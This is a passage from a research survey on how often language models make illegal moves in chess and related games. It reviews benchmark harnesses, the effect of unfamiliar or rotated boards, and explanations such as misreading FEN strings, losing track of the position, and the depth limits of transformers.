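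These percentages measure correct answers, not legal moves. They are relevant to legality because a model that misreads the table will apply even a rule it understands well to the wrong position, a problem it avoids when the position is given as a FEN string.

### How the test harness changes the rate

The four tests that measure legality use quite different harnesses.

| Test | What the model sees | Legal moves listed | After an illegal answer |
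|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Current position | Yes | Loses after ten in one turn |
| Jain and Kumar | A single position | No | No retry |
| Liu and colleagues, full games | Current position and last ten moves, or moves only | Usually | Five retries, then loses |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Current position and all moves | No | Three retries, then loses |

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the presentation of a position matters. They gave models the same 1,000 chess positions in different ways, and the table shows the share of legal answers. The first four models are reasoning models, and the rest are direct-answer models. The reasoning models play in Standard mode and the others in Blitz mode, except in the last column, where all of them play blindfold.

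| Model | Board and list of legal moves | Board only | Moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 89.8% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.4% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

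Giving models a list of legal moves hides most of the differences between them. The original Qwen3-8B was 88 percentage points behind o3 without a list, but only about three points behind with one. Choosing from a list mainly tests whether a model can follow instructions. The list also makes full games easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with it and 1616 without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

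Taking away the board can reverse the ranking of models. DeepSeek-R1 was 14 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when both saw the board, but 33 points behind when they saw only the moves. All four reasoning models did worse without the board, while the four direct-answer models did better, some only slightly. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao struggled to reconstruct the position, especially in long games. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B mostly seemed to guess a continuation from the last move. A list of moves resembles the game records in training data more closely than a FEN string does, which may have helped them guess.

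**Retries** reduce forfeits. Suppose a model fails on 20% of its attempts and a game takes 40 moves. If failures were independent, it would forfeit about 6% of games with the four attempts per turn that Game Arena allows, and about one in 400 with ChessArena's six. But models tend to repeat their errors, as they did in Chinese chess. In SPIN-Bench, GPT-4o mini made 17.2 illegal chess moves per 100 turns, and ten failures in a row ended 38.9% of its games. If each attempt had independently had a 17.2% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would have happened about once in 40 million turns.

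Retries can also raise the illegal-move rate. Every failure leads to another attempt at the same position, where the model is likely to fail again, so difficult positions count several times. This may be one reason the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse in full games than on single positions.

Feedback might help a model correct itself. Game Arena deliberately doesn't tell the model why a move is illegal, so the model has to find its own mistake. No two of these tests differ only in their feedback, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

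Unreadable answers can affect a model's measured illegal-move rate more than illegal moves do. In ChessArena's full games without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of o3's attempts were unreadable, 1.6% were illegal and 47.3% were legal. o3's illegal-move rate is 52.7% if unreadable answers count as illegal, and 3.3% if they are left out. Game Arena counts both kinds of failure together, yet o3 had fewer than two per game there. The difference probably has more to do with answer formats and output limits than with chess.

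### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between models in the same test and setting, or between settings that use the same positions, as in the table of ChessArena's 1,000 positions. The Ludo rates can be compared with one another but not with chess rates, because random answers are much more likely to be legal in Ludo. A Ludo player has at most four pieces to choose from, so a random choice is often legal, while a random pair of squares on a chessboard is almost never a legal move.

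Some figures from different tests can be roughly compared. GPT-4o played full games of chess with a list of legal moves in both SPIN-Bench and ChessArena. It made 2.7 illegal moves per 100 turns in SPIN-Bench, and 1.0% of its attempts were illegal in ChessArena's Bullet mode. Chen and colleagues' Chinese chess scores are closest in method to ChessArena's "board only" column, since both use single positions without a list of legal moves.

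In SPIN-Bench, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of legal moves, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, a year later, had to come up with its moves without one. The older models' low rates of illegal moves are therefore not evidence that they knew the rules of chess better than Gemini did.

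## Do models still follow the rules on unfamiliar boards?

Language models make far more illegal moves on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of well-known chess positions but in 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this gap, because the player is also in check much more often in the random positions.

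Both figures come from Pleiss and colleagues, who designed their chess test to separate recall from rule-following. A model that has read many recorded games can often find a legal move by recalling what people played in similar positions. If no recorded game contains a similar position, the model has to work from the rules. AI companies don't publish their training data, so Pleiss and colleagues used a database of 2.7 million games between strong players to estimate which positions a model has seen.

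### Three sets of chess positions

They made three sets of 500 positions, all under the ordinary rules of chess:

- **Known positions** occurred in at least 1,000 games in the database. A program found them by working outward from the starting position, one move at a time.
- **Random-move positions** come from playing ten random legal moves for each side. The program discarded any that appeared in the database.
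- **Random boards** have two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The program rejected impossible positions, such as those with a pawn on the last rank, and positions where the game was already over.

Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong players by choosing among an engine's top three moves, and new positions were common after about move nine.

The three sets differ in more than familiarity:

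| | Known | Random-move | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves available, on average | 26.3 | 31.2 | 19.8 |
| Side to move is in check | 0.4% | 3.4% | 54.0% |
| Material per side, in pawns | 39.0 | 37.8 | 24.7 |

### Illegal-move rates with little or no reasoning

Pleiss and colleagues first ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting. These are the illegal-move rates for the two newest models, with unreadable answers counted as illegal:

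| Model | Known | Random-move | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

In tests from September and October 2025, the three GPT models each gave an illegal move at least 70% of the time on random boards. Over all 1,500 positions, the rate was 74.7% for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort.

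The prompt asked for each move twice, first as a pair of squares (e2e4) and then in standard notation (e4). The rates above are for the standard notation. That notation gives a model an extra way to fail: if two knights can reach the same square, the move must specify which one, and the grading program rejects it otherwise. As a check, Pleiss and colleagues also graded the GPT models on the pairs of squares:

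| Model | Released | Known | Random-move | Random boards | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | August 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | August 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The pattern is the same in both notations, though the rates differ. On random-move positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort had a rate of 21% with pairs of squares and about 29% in standard notation. GPT-3.5 did worse overall with pairs of squares, perhaps because standard notation is much more common in books and articles about chess.

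Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing, especially on unfamiliar positions. In standard notation, the overall illegal-move rate fell by 44% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but by only 18% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On random boards, GPT-5 at minimal effort was barely better than GPT-4o.

But this comparison uses GPT-5 with its reasoning almost switched off. At moderate reasoning effort, its overall rate was 4.1%, about a ninth of GPT-4o's. Progress did slow for answers given without much reasoning, at least across these three models from one company. But much of the improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5 came from reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models as a whole are improving more slowly.

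### What reasoning changed

At moderate effort, GPT-5 still gave an illegal move on 12.4% of random boards. In standard notation the rate was 12.2%, or 61 of 500 boards, calculated from its separate rates in and out of check. It made these errors despite using about five times as many tokens on random boards as on known positions. It averaged 3,426 tokens on known positions, 11,800 on random-move positions and 16,953 on random boards.

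Reasoning still removed about four-fifths of the illegal moves on random boards, and all of them on random-move positions. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Pleiss and colleagues that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They base this on move quality. For every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the average centipawn loss fell by 22.5% on known positions, 7.2% on random-move positions and 3.8% on random boards.

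These figures are the total percentage reduction in loss divided by the number of tokens used. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must be low when a model writes a lot. On random-move positions, reasoning reduced the loss by 85%, compared with 77% on known positions, yet the reduction per 1,000 tokens was only a third as large. The lower figure shows that models need more tokens on unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't show that their reasoning depends on memory.

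### Are random boards simply harder?

Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves better evidence of a failure to generalise than bad moves. Anyone might play worse in a strange position, because strong players rely on patterns they have seen before. But the rules are the same on every board, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps and no judgment. A player who knows the rules should therefore need more time on a strange board, but shouldn't break the rules more often. (They cite an experiment in which people's error rates stayed below 1% in an unfamiliar notation, but they didn't test people on their own boards.)

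The weakness of this argument is that some rules matter much more on some boards than on others. Suppose a model ignores checks but follows every other rule, so that 90% of its moves are illegal when it is in check and none are otherwise. Its illegal-move rate would be 0.4% on known positions, 3% on random-move positions and 49% on random boards. Gemini 3 Flash's actual rates were 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. A model that ignores checks equally on all boards could therefore show most of the increase on random boards, even if familiarity made no difference.

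Checks account for much of the increase. On random boards, 57% of GPT-3.5's illegal moves came when the player was in check, as did 97% of those by GPT-5 at moderate effort.

GPT-5 at moderate effort made two illegal moves on the 230 random boards where it was not in check. Its illegal-move rate on random boards would have been about 1.6% instead of 12.2% if checks had been as rare there as in random-move positions.

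Checks don't explain the whole increase. When GPT-4o was not in check, its illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% on random-move positions to 51.7% on random boards. The other models' rates rose too, although GPT-5's two errors at moderate effort could easily be chance. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because randomly scattered rooks, bishops and queens probably create more pins, in which a piece shields its king from attack and usually can't move away.

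Random boards probably have fewer legal moves because of checks, which leave a player few ways out. If boards in check average five legal moves, the random boards not in check must average about 37, more than either of the other sets. A shortage of legal moves would then not explain errors on those boards.

**Unreadable answers** matter only for Claude. It gave 456 illegal answers out of 1,500 across the three sets, and nearly half of these (216, or 14.4% of all its answers) contained no readable move. Most of the unreadable answers were on random boards, where Claude reasoned first and hit the token limit before giving a move, although the required format put the move before the justification.

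Even if all of those cut-off answers had ended in a legal move, Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards would have been about 33%, nearly twice its rate on random-move positions. For the other models, at most 0.7% of answers were unreadable, far too few to explain the increase.

The best evidence that familiarity matters is that models made more illegal moves in random-move positions than in known ones. The illegal-move rate rose from 0.2% to 8.2% for Gemini, from 2.2% to 17.0% for Claude and, with pairs of squares, from 3.0% to 21.0% for GPT-5 at minimal effort. The two sets have almost the same material. Checks are rare in both, and the extra checks in random-move positions could add at most three percentage points to the rate. Random-move positions also allow more legal moves, which should make a legal answer easier to find.

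The known positions all come from the first few moves of a game, because the program that collected them stopped when it had 500. Most pieces are still on their starting squares, and a handful of common opening moves are legal in nearly all of these positions, so the positions are simple as well as familiar. Well-known positions from later in the game would make a better comparison.

### A small network trained only on chess

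Unfamiliar boards don't always cause so many illegal moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 526 million positions from online games, each paired with Stockfish's chosen move. Language models are the same type of network, but this one was trained only on chess. Its input is a position in FEN, and it can output any move, legal or not.

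Before training, they removed every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind and on others that it could not have seen:

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% |
| Two bishops of one side on the same colour of square | 97.6% |
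| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% |
| Starting positions with the back rank shuffled | 96.5% and 97.0% (two sets) |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks against a lone king | 90.2% |

The network also made more illegal moves as the boards became stranger, but the increase was much smaller than for the general models. A transformer can evidently learn to apply the rules of chess to boards well outside its training data.

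However, the comparison favors the small network, because these tests leave out check, the situation that caused most of the illegal moves on random boards. Neither side is in check in a shuffled starting position. On the boards full of knights, the network plays White and Black has only a king, so White can't be in check.

The quality of the network's play fell much more than its rate of legal moves. On the boards full of knights, it chose Stockfish's top move 2% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary games. This supports the view of Pleiss and colleagues that following the rules and choosing good moves should be judged separately. However, the 2% figure may understate the quality of its play, since many moves may be almost equally good when one side has so many extra pieces.

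### Rotated and mirrored boards

An illegal move on an unfamiliar board may also come from misreading the board. Pleiss and colleagues note that a tokenizer may split the FEN string of a common position into familiar tokens but that of a random board into odd fragments. They used only FEN, so we can't tell from their results how much this matters.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test with rotated boards. They removed the pawns from 500 chess positions and asked six models to evaluate each position before and after a 180-degree rotation. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so without pawns or castling, a rotated position has exactly the same value as the original.

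Here is a simple example, with a mirror image for comparison. White has a king and a rook, and Black has a king:

```
Original   4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3 w
Rotated    3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4 w
Mirrored   3k4/8/8/8/8/8/8/3K3R w
```

Rotation reverses the whole description of the board, so White's pieces come first. Mirroring reverses only the order within each rank, and the result still looks like an ordinary position.

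All six models failed on rotated boards, giving consistent evaluations for between 1.6% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) and 10.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of rotated pairs. Hu and colleagues counted two evaluations as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight. In a separate set of mirrored pairs, 76.0% were consistent for DeepSeek, 73.2% for GPT-5.1 and 71.0% for Kimi K2 Turbo.

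The models often described the rotated boards incorrectly. They were allowed to decline to evaluate illegal positions, and they wrongly rejected a rotated position as illegal or impossible in 1,324 of 3,000 cases. Of these answers, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Before the rotation, the same positions led to only 355 refusals of any kind.

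GPT-5.1 mostly failed differently. For 366 of the pairs, it assigned each board an ordinary score, but only 14 of these pairs stayed within the 300-centipawn limit.

The models also accepted many positions that were actually illegal. Hu and colleagues gave them 500 such boards, including some with two white kings or no black king. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of them, but DeepSeek rejected only 44.2% and evaluated the rest as if they were legal.

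This test didn't require models to make moves, so it doesn't measure how often they make illegal ones. But a model that reports a second king has the wrong board state.

Rotation may not be the only cause of the failures. Removing the pawns made even the original positions unusual, and in 223 pairs the original allowed castling while the rotated position didn't. Hu and colleagues addressed the castling difference by keeping only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned first and still failed on rotated boards.

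Changing only the format did much less harm to most models. When Hu and colleagues described positions from real games in plain English instead of FEN, 97.4% of GPT-5.1's evaluations were consistent with its earlier ones. Grok had the lowest share, at 54.2%. GPT-5.1 therefore copes much better with an unusual description of a familiar board than with an unusual board in FEN. The test used only positions from early in real games, so it doesn't show whether models would read random or rotated boards more easily in plain English than in FEN.

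### Game rules with the names replaced

Changing a game's words can also make it unfamiliar. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the full rules of 35 games, including chess, checkers, Othello and Connect Four, written in the formal Game Description Language. This language defines every legal action and every change to the board with logical rules, so a program can check a model's answers exactly.

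One task was to list every legal action in a given position. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all the legal actions and no others:

| Model | Correct lists, all 35 games | Correct lists, chess |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.1% | 0% |

Listing every legal move is much harder than naming one, since a single omission makes the whole list wrong. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists had an average overlap of 78% with the correct ones (the number of moves in both lists divided by the number in either), so it would name a legal move far more often than 15% of the time. When it only had to apply a given chess move and write down the new position, it was exactly right 85% of the time.

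These lists used the original names, such as "cell" and "opponent". Świechowski and colleagues report the effect of replacing the names only for a different task, in which the model received five moves and had to work out the resulting position. They replaced each name with a random string ("cell" became "AoinIj6"), a numbered placeholder ("term12") or an unrelated word ("openvessel"). The rules stayed logically the same. The table shows how often the final position was exactly right:

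| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and conclude that strong models can follow rules without familiar words. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop with random strings was small enough to be due to chance, but not GPT-OSS 120B, which lost about four-fifths of its correct answers with random strings and nearly all of them with unrelated words.

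Three of the four models either did worse with unrelated words than with meaningless strings, by more than chance would explain, or were too weak for the difference to matter. The words' usual meanings may have interfered with applying the rules. But placeholders such as "term12" and "term13" are easy to confuse with each other.

The original names helped more in longer move sequences. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

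Familiar names sometimes lower accuracy, however. In standard checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% of positions exactly right with the original names, 90% with placeholders and 95% with random strings. Each score appears to rest on only 20 positions, so chance may have played a part. But a model that recognises a game may also follow the rules it learned in training instead of the ones in the prompt. Świechowski and colleagues found this in a trading game called farmers, whose description leaves out two rules that common sense would suggest. The Gemini models applied the missing rules and so gave the wrong position.

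## Where in the process does an illegal move arise?

An illegal move can arise at several points between the prompt and the answer. Experiments show that language models misread boards and lose track of positions they must work out from a list of moves. Individual answers also show models misapplying rules about blocking and the king's safety, but the studies that quote these answers don't count them. A model may also have the right information and fail to use it, but this idea comes mainly from studies of small networks trained on a single game, so for general models it is an inference.

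| Possible cause | With the board shown | With only the moves given | Evidence in general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the text board | Yes | No board to read | Shown |
| Losing track of the position | Only when looking ahead | Yes | Shown |
| Misapplying a movement or blocking rule | Yes | Yes | Seen in single answers |
| Missing a threat to the king | Yes | Yes | Errors cluster in check; the reason is inferred |
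| Having the right information but not using it | Yes | Yes | Inferred |

Some rejected answers contain no illegal move. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models play by issuing text commands, about 65% of interrupted games ended because the model gave too many wrong responses. The benchmark's error analysis concludes that most failures come from wrong commands rather than illegal moves. However, "wrong responses" include both those the program couldn't read and those that didn't lead to a valid move, so the 65% figure doesn't separate the two.

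### Board shown or moves only

If the harness shows the full board at every turn, forgetting earlier moves can't cause an illegal move. A model that tries to move a piece that isn't there has either misread the board or failed to retain what it read. If the harness gives only the moves so far, the model has to track the position itself, and an illegal move may also result from an error in that tracking.

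An increase in illegal moves late in the game does not by itself show forgetting. In Game Arena, most failures came in the second half of the game even though the prompt contained the current position. In ChessArena, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that illegal moves and unreadable answers became less likely as games went on. They think this is because endgame positions are simpler. The two results aren't directly comparable, because most of the ChessArena models could choose from a list of legal moves.

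The distinction is harder to draw when a model looks ahead. A model that is given the current board but calculates three moves ahead has to track the board through moves that exist only in its own text. The Chinese chess models of Chai and colleagues often failed at this, although they had a list of legal first moves. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) classifies the errors in chess commentary written by language models. It defines a legality error as a failure to track the board across moves that leads to an unplayable move or line, and it puts misplacing a piece on the current board in a separate category.

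### Misreading the board

A FEN string doesn't name the square of any piece, so the reader has to count. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, quote an answer by GPT-5 about a position whose sixth rank is `p2bp1Np`. Here is that rank square by square:

| Character | Squares | Contents | Squares counted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a6 | Black pawn | 1 |
| 2 | b6, c6 | Empty | 3 |
| b | d6 | Black bishop | 4 |
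| p | e6 | Black pawn | 5 |
| 1 | f6 | Empty | 6 |
| N | g6 | White knight | 7 |
| p | h6 | Black pawn | 8 |

GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, was asked a tactics question about a position with a White knight on g6. It put the knight on f6, where it would be if the reader skipped the digit 1 in the string that encodes the position, and then described an attack down the f-file that didn't exist. In a game, the same mistake could lead a model to move a knight from an empty square. Files are harder to read than ranks because the squares of a file are scattered through the string, so the reader has to count again in every rank.

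ChessQA has 3,500 questions in five categories. Structural questions test the rules and the state of the board, with tasks such as listing the pieces, listing the legal moves or updating a position. The other categories involve recognizing recurring patterns (Motifs), solving puzzles (Short Tactics), estimating who is ahead (Position Judgment) and choosing a fitting comment (Semantic). Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 23 runs.

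GPT-5 with reasoning had the best overall score, 79.3%, and only four runs scored above 50%. GPT-5 got 97% of Structural questions right but only 40% of Position Judgment questions, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. Short Tactics was the hardest category, with an average of 17.4% over all runs. By October 2025, the best model rarely failed at reading a board and applying the rules, but it still got about 33 of the 1,100 Structural questions wrong.

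Wen and colleagues also tested whether difficulty reading the position lowered models' accuracy, by adding a list of every piece and its square to the prompt. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The list contains only information already in the FEN string, so the gain must come from easier reading. A little of the gain may be trivial, since one task asks for exactly this list, but that task has only 100 questions and can account for at most 2.9 percentage points.

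This is the best evidence that misreading causes errors. Misreading can't be the only cause, because both models still got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong. Many of those questions, though, need skill as well as knowledge of the rules.

Drawing the board as a grid doesn't remove the problem. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, began their study after seeing models make invalid moves in games such as Connect Four because they had misunderstood the board. They tested two OpenAI models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning, on square grids of dots and symbols. The table shows average accuracy on the five smallest grids and then on the five largest:

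| Task (range of grid widths) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quadrant that contains an X (2–300) | 80%, 22% | 86%, 35% | 98%, 61% | 98%, 58% |
| Reflect the X across the centre line (2–200) | 6%, 0% | 14%, 0% | 62%, 0% | 70%, 0% |
| Find the nearest and farthest letters (10–200) | 44%, 0% | 76%, 8% | 96%, 40% | 100%, 16% |
| Locate a three-letter word (5–100) | 15%, 0% | 72.5%, 0% | 95%, 2% | 95%, 0% |
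| Slide the X until it hits a wall or the edge (5–75) | 28%, 8% | 64%, 16% | 92%, 2% | 88%, 20% |
| Make six such slides in a row (5–75) | 16%, 0% | 28%, 0% | 32%, 0% | 32%, 4% |

The largest grids are far bigger than any ordinary game board, so the scores on small grids matter more here. Even some of the small grids are much larger than a chessboard; in the sliding task, for example, the five smallest range from 5×5 to 25×25. Bai and colleagues ran each combination of model and grid size only ten times, so small differences in score mean little.

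They also checked whether each wrong answer followed from where the model thought the X was. In the quadrant task it usually did, because the model had misplaced the X and then correctly named the quadrant of that position. In the reflection task, both versions of Claude always reflected the X correctly from the position they had read, so all their errors came from misreading. In the distance task, however, about half of each model's errors were arithmetic mistakes.

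Accuracy in the quadrant task also improved when Bai and colleagues removed the spaces between the dots. With spaces, the tokenizer of the OpenAI models makes every dot a separate token, and the model has to count them. Without spaces, the tokenizer can pack up to 32 dots into one token, which leaves less to count and makes the X stand out.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words.

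Evidence from Go points to other causes. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them on a grid. *TsuGO* (2026) audits models' wrong answers to life-and-death problems, in which the player must work out whether a group of stones can survive. Placing a stone wrongly at the start was comparatively rare, though it spoiled everything the model calculated afterwards. More often, the model never considered the right line of play, trusted a weak one, or lost track of the stones as it worked through the moves. However, a model can fail to solve a Go problem while making only legal moves.

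### Losing track of the game

Several studies have tested state tracking by asking models for the position instead of a move. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models received a FEN string and one to five moves and had to write the resulting FEN. All the models did poorly, even though five moves change only a few squares. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reconstruct positions from move lists, which it did less accurately as the lists grew. They scored each reconstruction by the continuations it would allow, so a mistake counted to the extent that it changed which moves were legal.

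GPT-5 did much better a few months later. ChessQA has three state-tracking tasks of 100 questions each, in which the model applies up to 15 moves. Even if all of GPT-5's Structural errors came in these tasks, it still wrote the exact position about 89% of the time, though a full game has many more than 15 moves.

In theory, long games should also be harder for a transformer, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. The number of sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token therefore depends on its depth and doesn't grow with the length of the input. A game of 80 moves needs twice as many updates to the board as a game of 40, but the model has the same number of layers for both.

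Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, make this precise using two classes of problems:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input and some gates can test whether at least $k$ of their inputs are on. Earlier work proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in this class.
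- **NC¹** allows the depth of the circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. One of its hardest problems is to follow five objects through a list of shuffles and work out where each one ends up.

Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles in one pass.

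Merrill and colleagues then turn the shuffling problem into chess. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, and translate each shuffle into a fixed series of chess moves that rearranges these five pieces. Any method that could always give the final position could also solve the shuffling problem, so tracking a chess position is at least as hard.

The argument depends on start-and-end notation. For example, Black can swap the rook on a8 with the queen on b8 by playing a8a7, b8a8, a7b7 and b7b8, with harmless White moves in between. These moves don't show which piece is the rook, so the reader has to know where both pieces stood before. Standard notation names the piece that moves, which may make tracking easier. Chinese chess move lists also often use the start-and-end form (h2e2), but the proof covers only chess.

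The theorem is about arbitrarily long move lists and the hardest cases, but real games are limited in length and are not the hardest cases. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small networks on 10 million human games to output the exact position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest transformer had only six layers and about 40 million parameters, but it got at least 99.95% of positions in new human games exactly right. In games of random legal moves with the same lengths, it got at least 96.6% right.

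Six layers are therefore enough to track ordinary games almost perfectly, if the training requires it. When a much larger general model loses track after 20 moves, the reason is more likely its general training, which rarely requires it to track the exact board position, than the theoretical limit.

Even these specialised networks had difficulty with longer games. Random games often last much longer than human ones, and on full-length random games the best of Walker and Lyons's networks was right for about 80% of positions. The worst of their large networks, at 61%, was a recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each move, so the difficulty isn't confined to transformers.

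The limit doesn't explain errors when the board is in the prompt, because checking one move on a board of fixed size takes the same number of steps however long the game has lasted.

### Why written reasoning helps with tracking

A model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The text serves as a memory, and a longer text allows more successive steps. To track a game, the model can write down the position after each move and then update only the latest position for the next move.

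Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing this takes. For an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best |
| About $n$ | Any problem that requires updating one of a fixed number of states as each symbol arrives |
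| A polynomial in $n$ | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume small changes to the standard transformer design. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to solve the five-object shuffling problem. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), likewise reports that essentially all known results confine transformers without written reasoning to TC⁰, and that written reasoning takes them beyond it.

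These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce one or that a model will record its intermediate steps carefully. In ChessArena's blindfold test, DeepSeek-R1 could have written out the position after every move, but it still gave a legal move far less often than when it was shown the board.

### Movement and blocking

It is difficult to show that a model has misapplied a rule, because a test first has to exclude the possibility that the model misread the board. In the sliding task in *Stuck in the Matrix*, an X travels in a straight line until something stops it, much like a Rook. The models often moved the X through walls. Bai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had mistaken where the walls were or had failed to stop at them.

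One of GPT-5's answers in ChessQA is clearer, because the model first listed the pieces and got every square right. Black was to move in this position:

`3r1q1k/p2nNpp1/1p2p2p/8/nPP4Q/P4N2/5PPP/3R2K1 b`

GPT-5 rejected the best move, d7f6, which brings a Black knight to f6. In the line it calculated, White captures the rook on d8, Black's queen recaptures, White's other knight gives check from g6, and White's queen on h4 then takes the queen on d8. That last capture is illegal because Black's knight on f6 would block the diagonal from h4 to d8.

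GPT-5 had considered moving the knight to e5 or f6, and treated the two moves alike. If the knight goes to e5, the queen's path is clear and the line works, but on f6 the knight blocks the queen. The model probably failed to update its representation of the board with the knight on f6, since it had surely learned that a queen can't jump over a knight. If so, the error is as much in tracking the position as in recognizing a blocked path.

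Wen and colleagues list this answer under mistakes about legality, but GPT-5's final choice, g7g5, was legal. An illegal move in a model's reasoning can lead to a legal but bad answer as well as an illegal one, so a count of illegal answers misses some of these mistakes.

When errors cluster around one rule, as Qwen-Plus's did in Ludo, they are better evidence that the model has trouble with that rule, although miscounting could also explain them.

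### Threats to the king

On Pleiss and colleagues' random boards, models made far more illegal moves when they were in check. The model may have failed to detect the check, played a move that didn't end it, or moved the king to another attacked square, but the result doesn't show which.

A model can also apply the king-safety rule to the wrong position, because it has to work out what the board will look like after its move. *RetroChessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out how a chess position came about, includes an example. A model ruled out b8 as the square from which Black's king had just moved, because White's queen attacked b8. But a king may be in check before its move as long as it is safe afterward, and this king had escaped by capturing a bishop on b7.

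The model had clearly learned a rule about attacked kings, but it applied the rule to the position before the move instead of the one after it, so it called a legal move impossible. The same mistake could make an illegal move seem legal, though the benchmark doesn't estimate how common the mistake is.

Another possible explanation is that models have seen too few checks, because most positions in recorded games don't involve one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a test of this idea on small chess networks, with 9.7 to 163 million parameters, whose training games contained no checks. The networks were tested on pairs of boards where the same piece had the same two moves, but only the first move ended the check on one board and only the second did on the other.

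A network that ignored the check would tend to prefer the same move on both boards and fail, and one that chose at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The four networks preferred the legal move on both boards in 57% to 72% of pairs and failed on the rest. They had evidently learned enough about king safety to answer some checks legally, even though their training games contained no checks. They may have learned this because players in those games never moved a king onto an attacked square or moved a pinned piece away.

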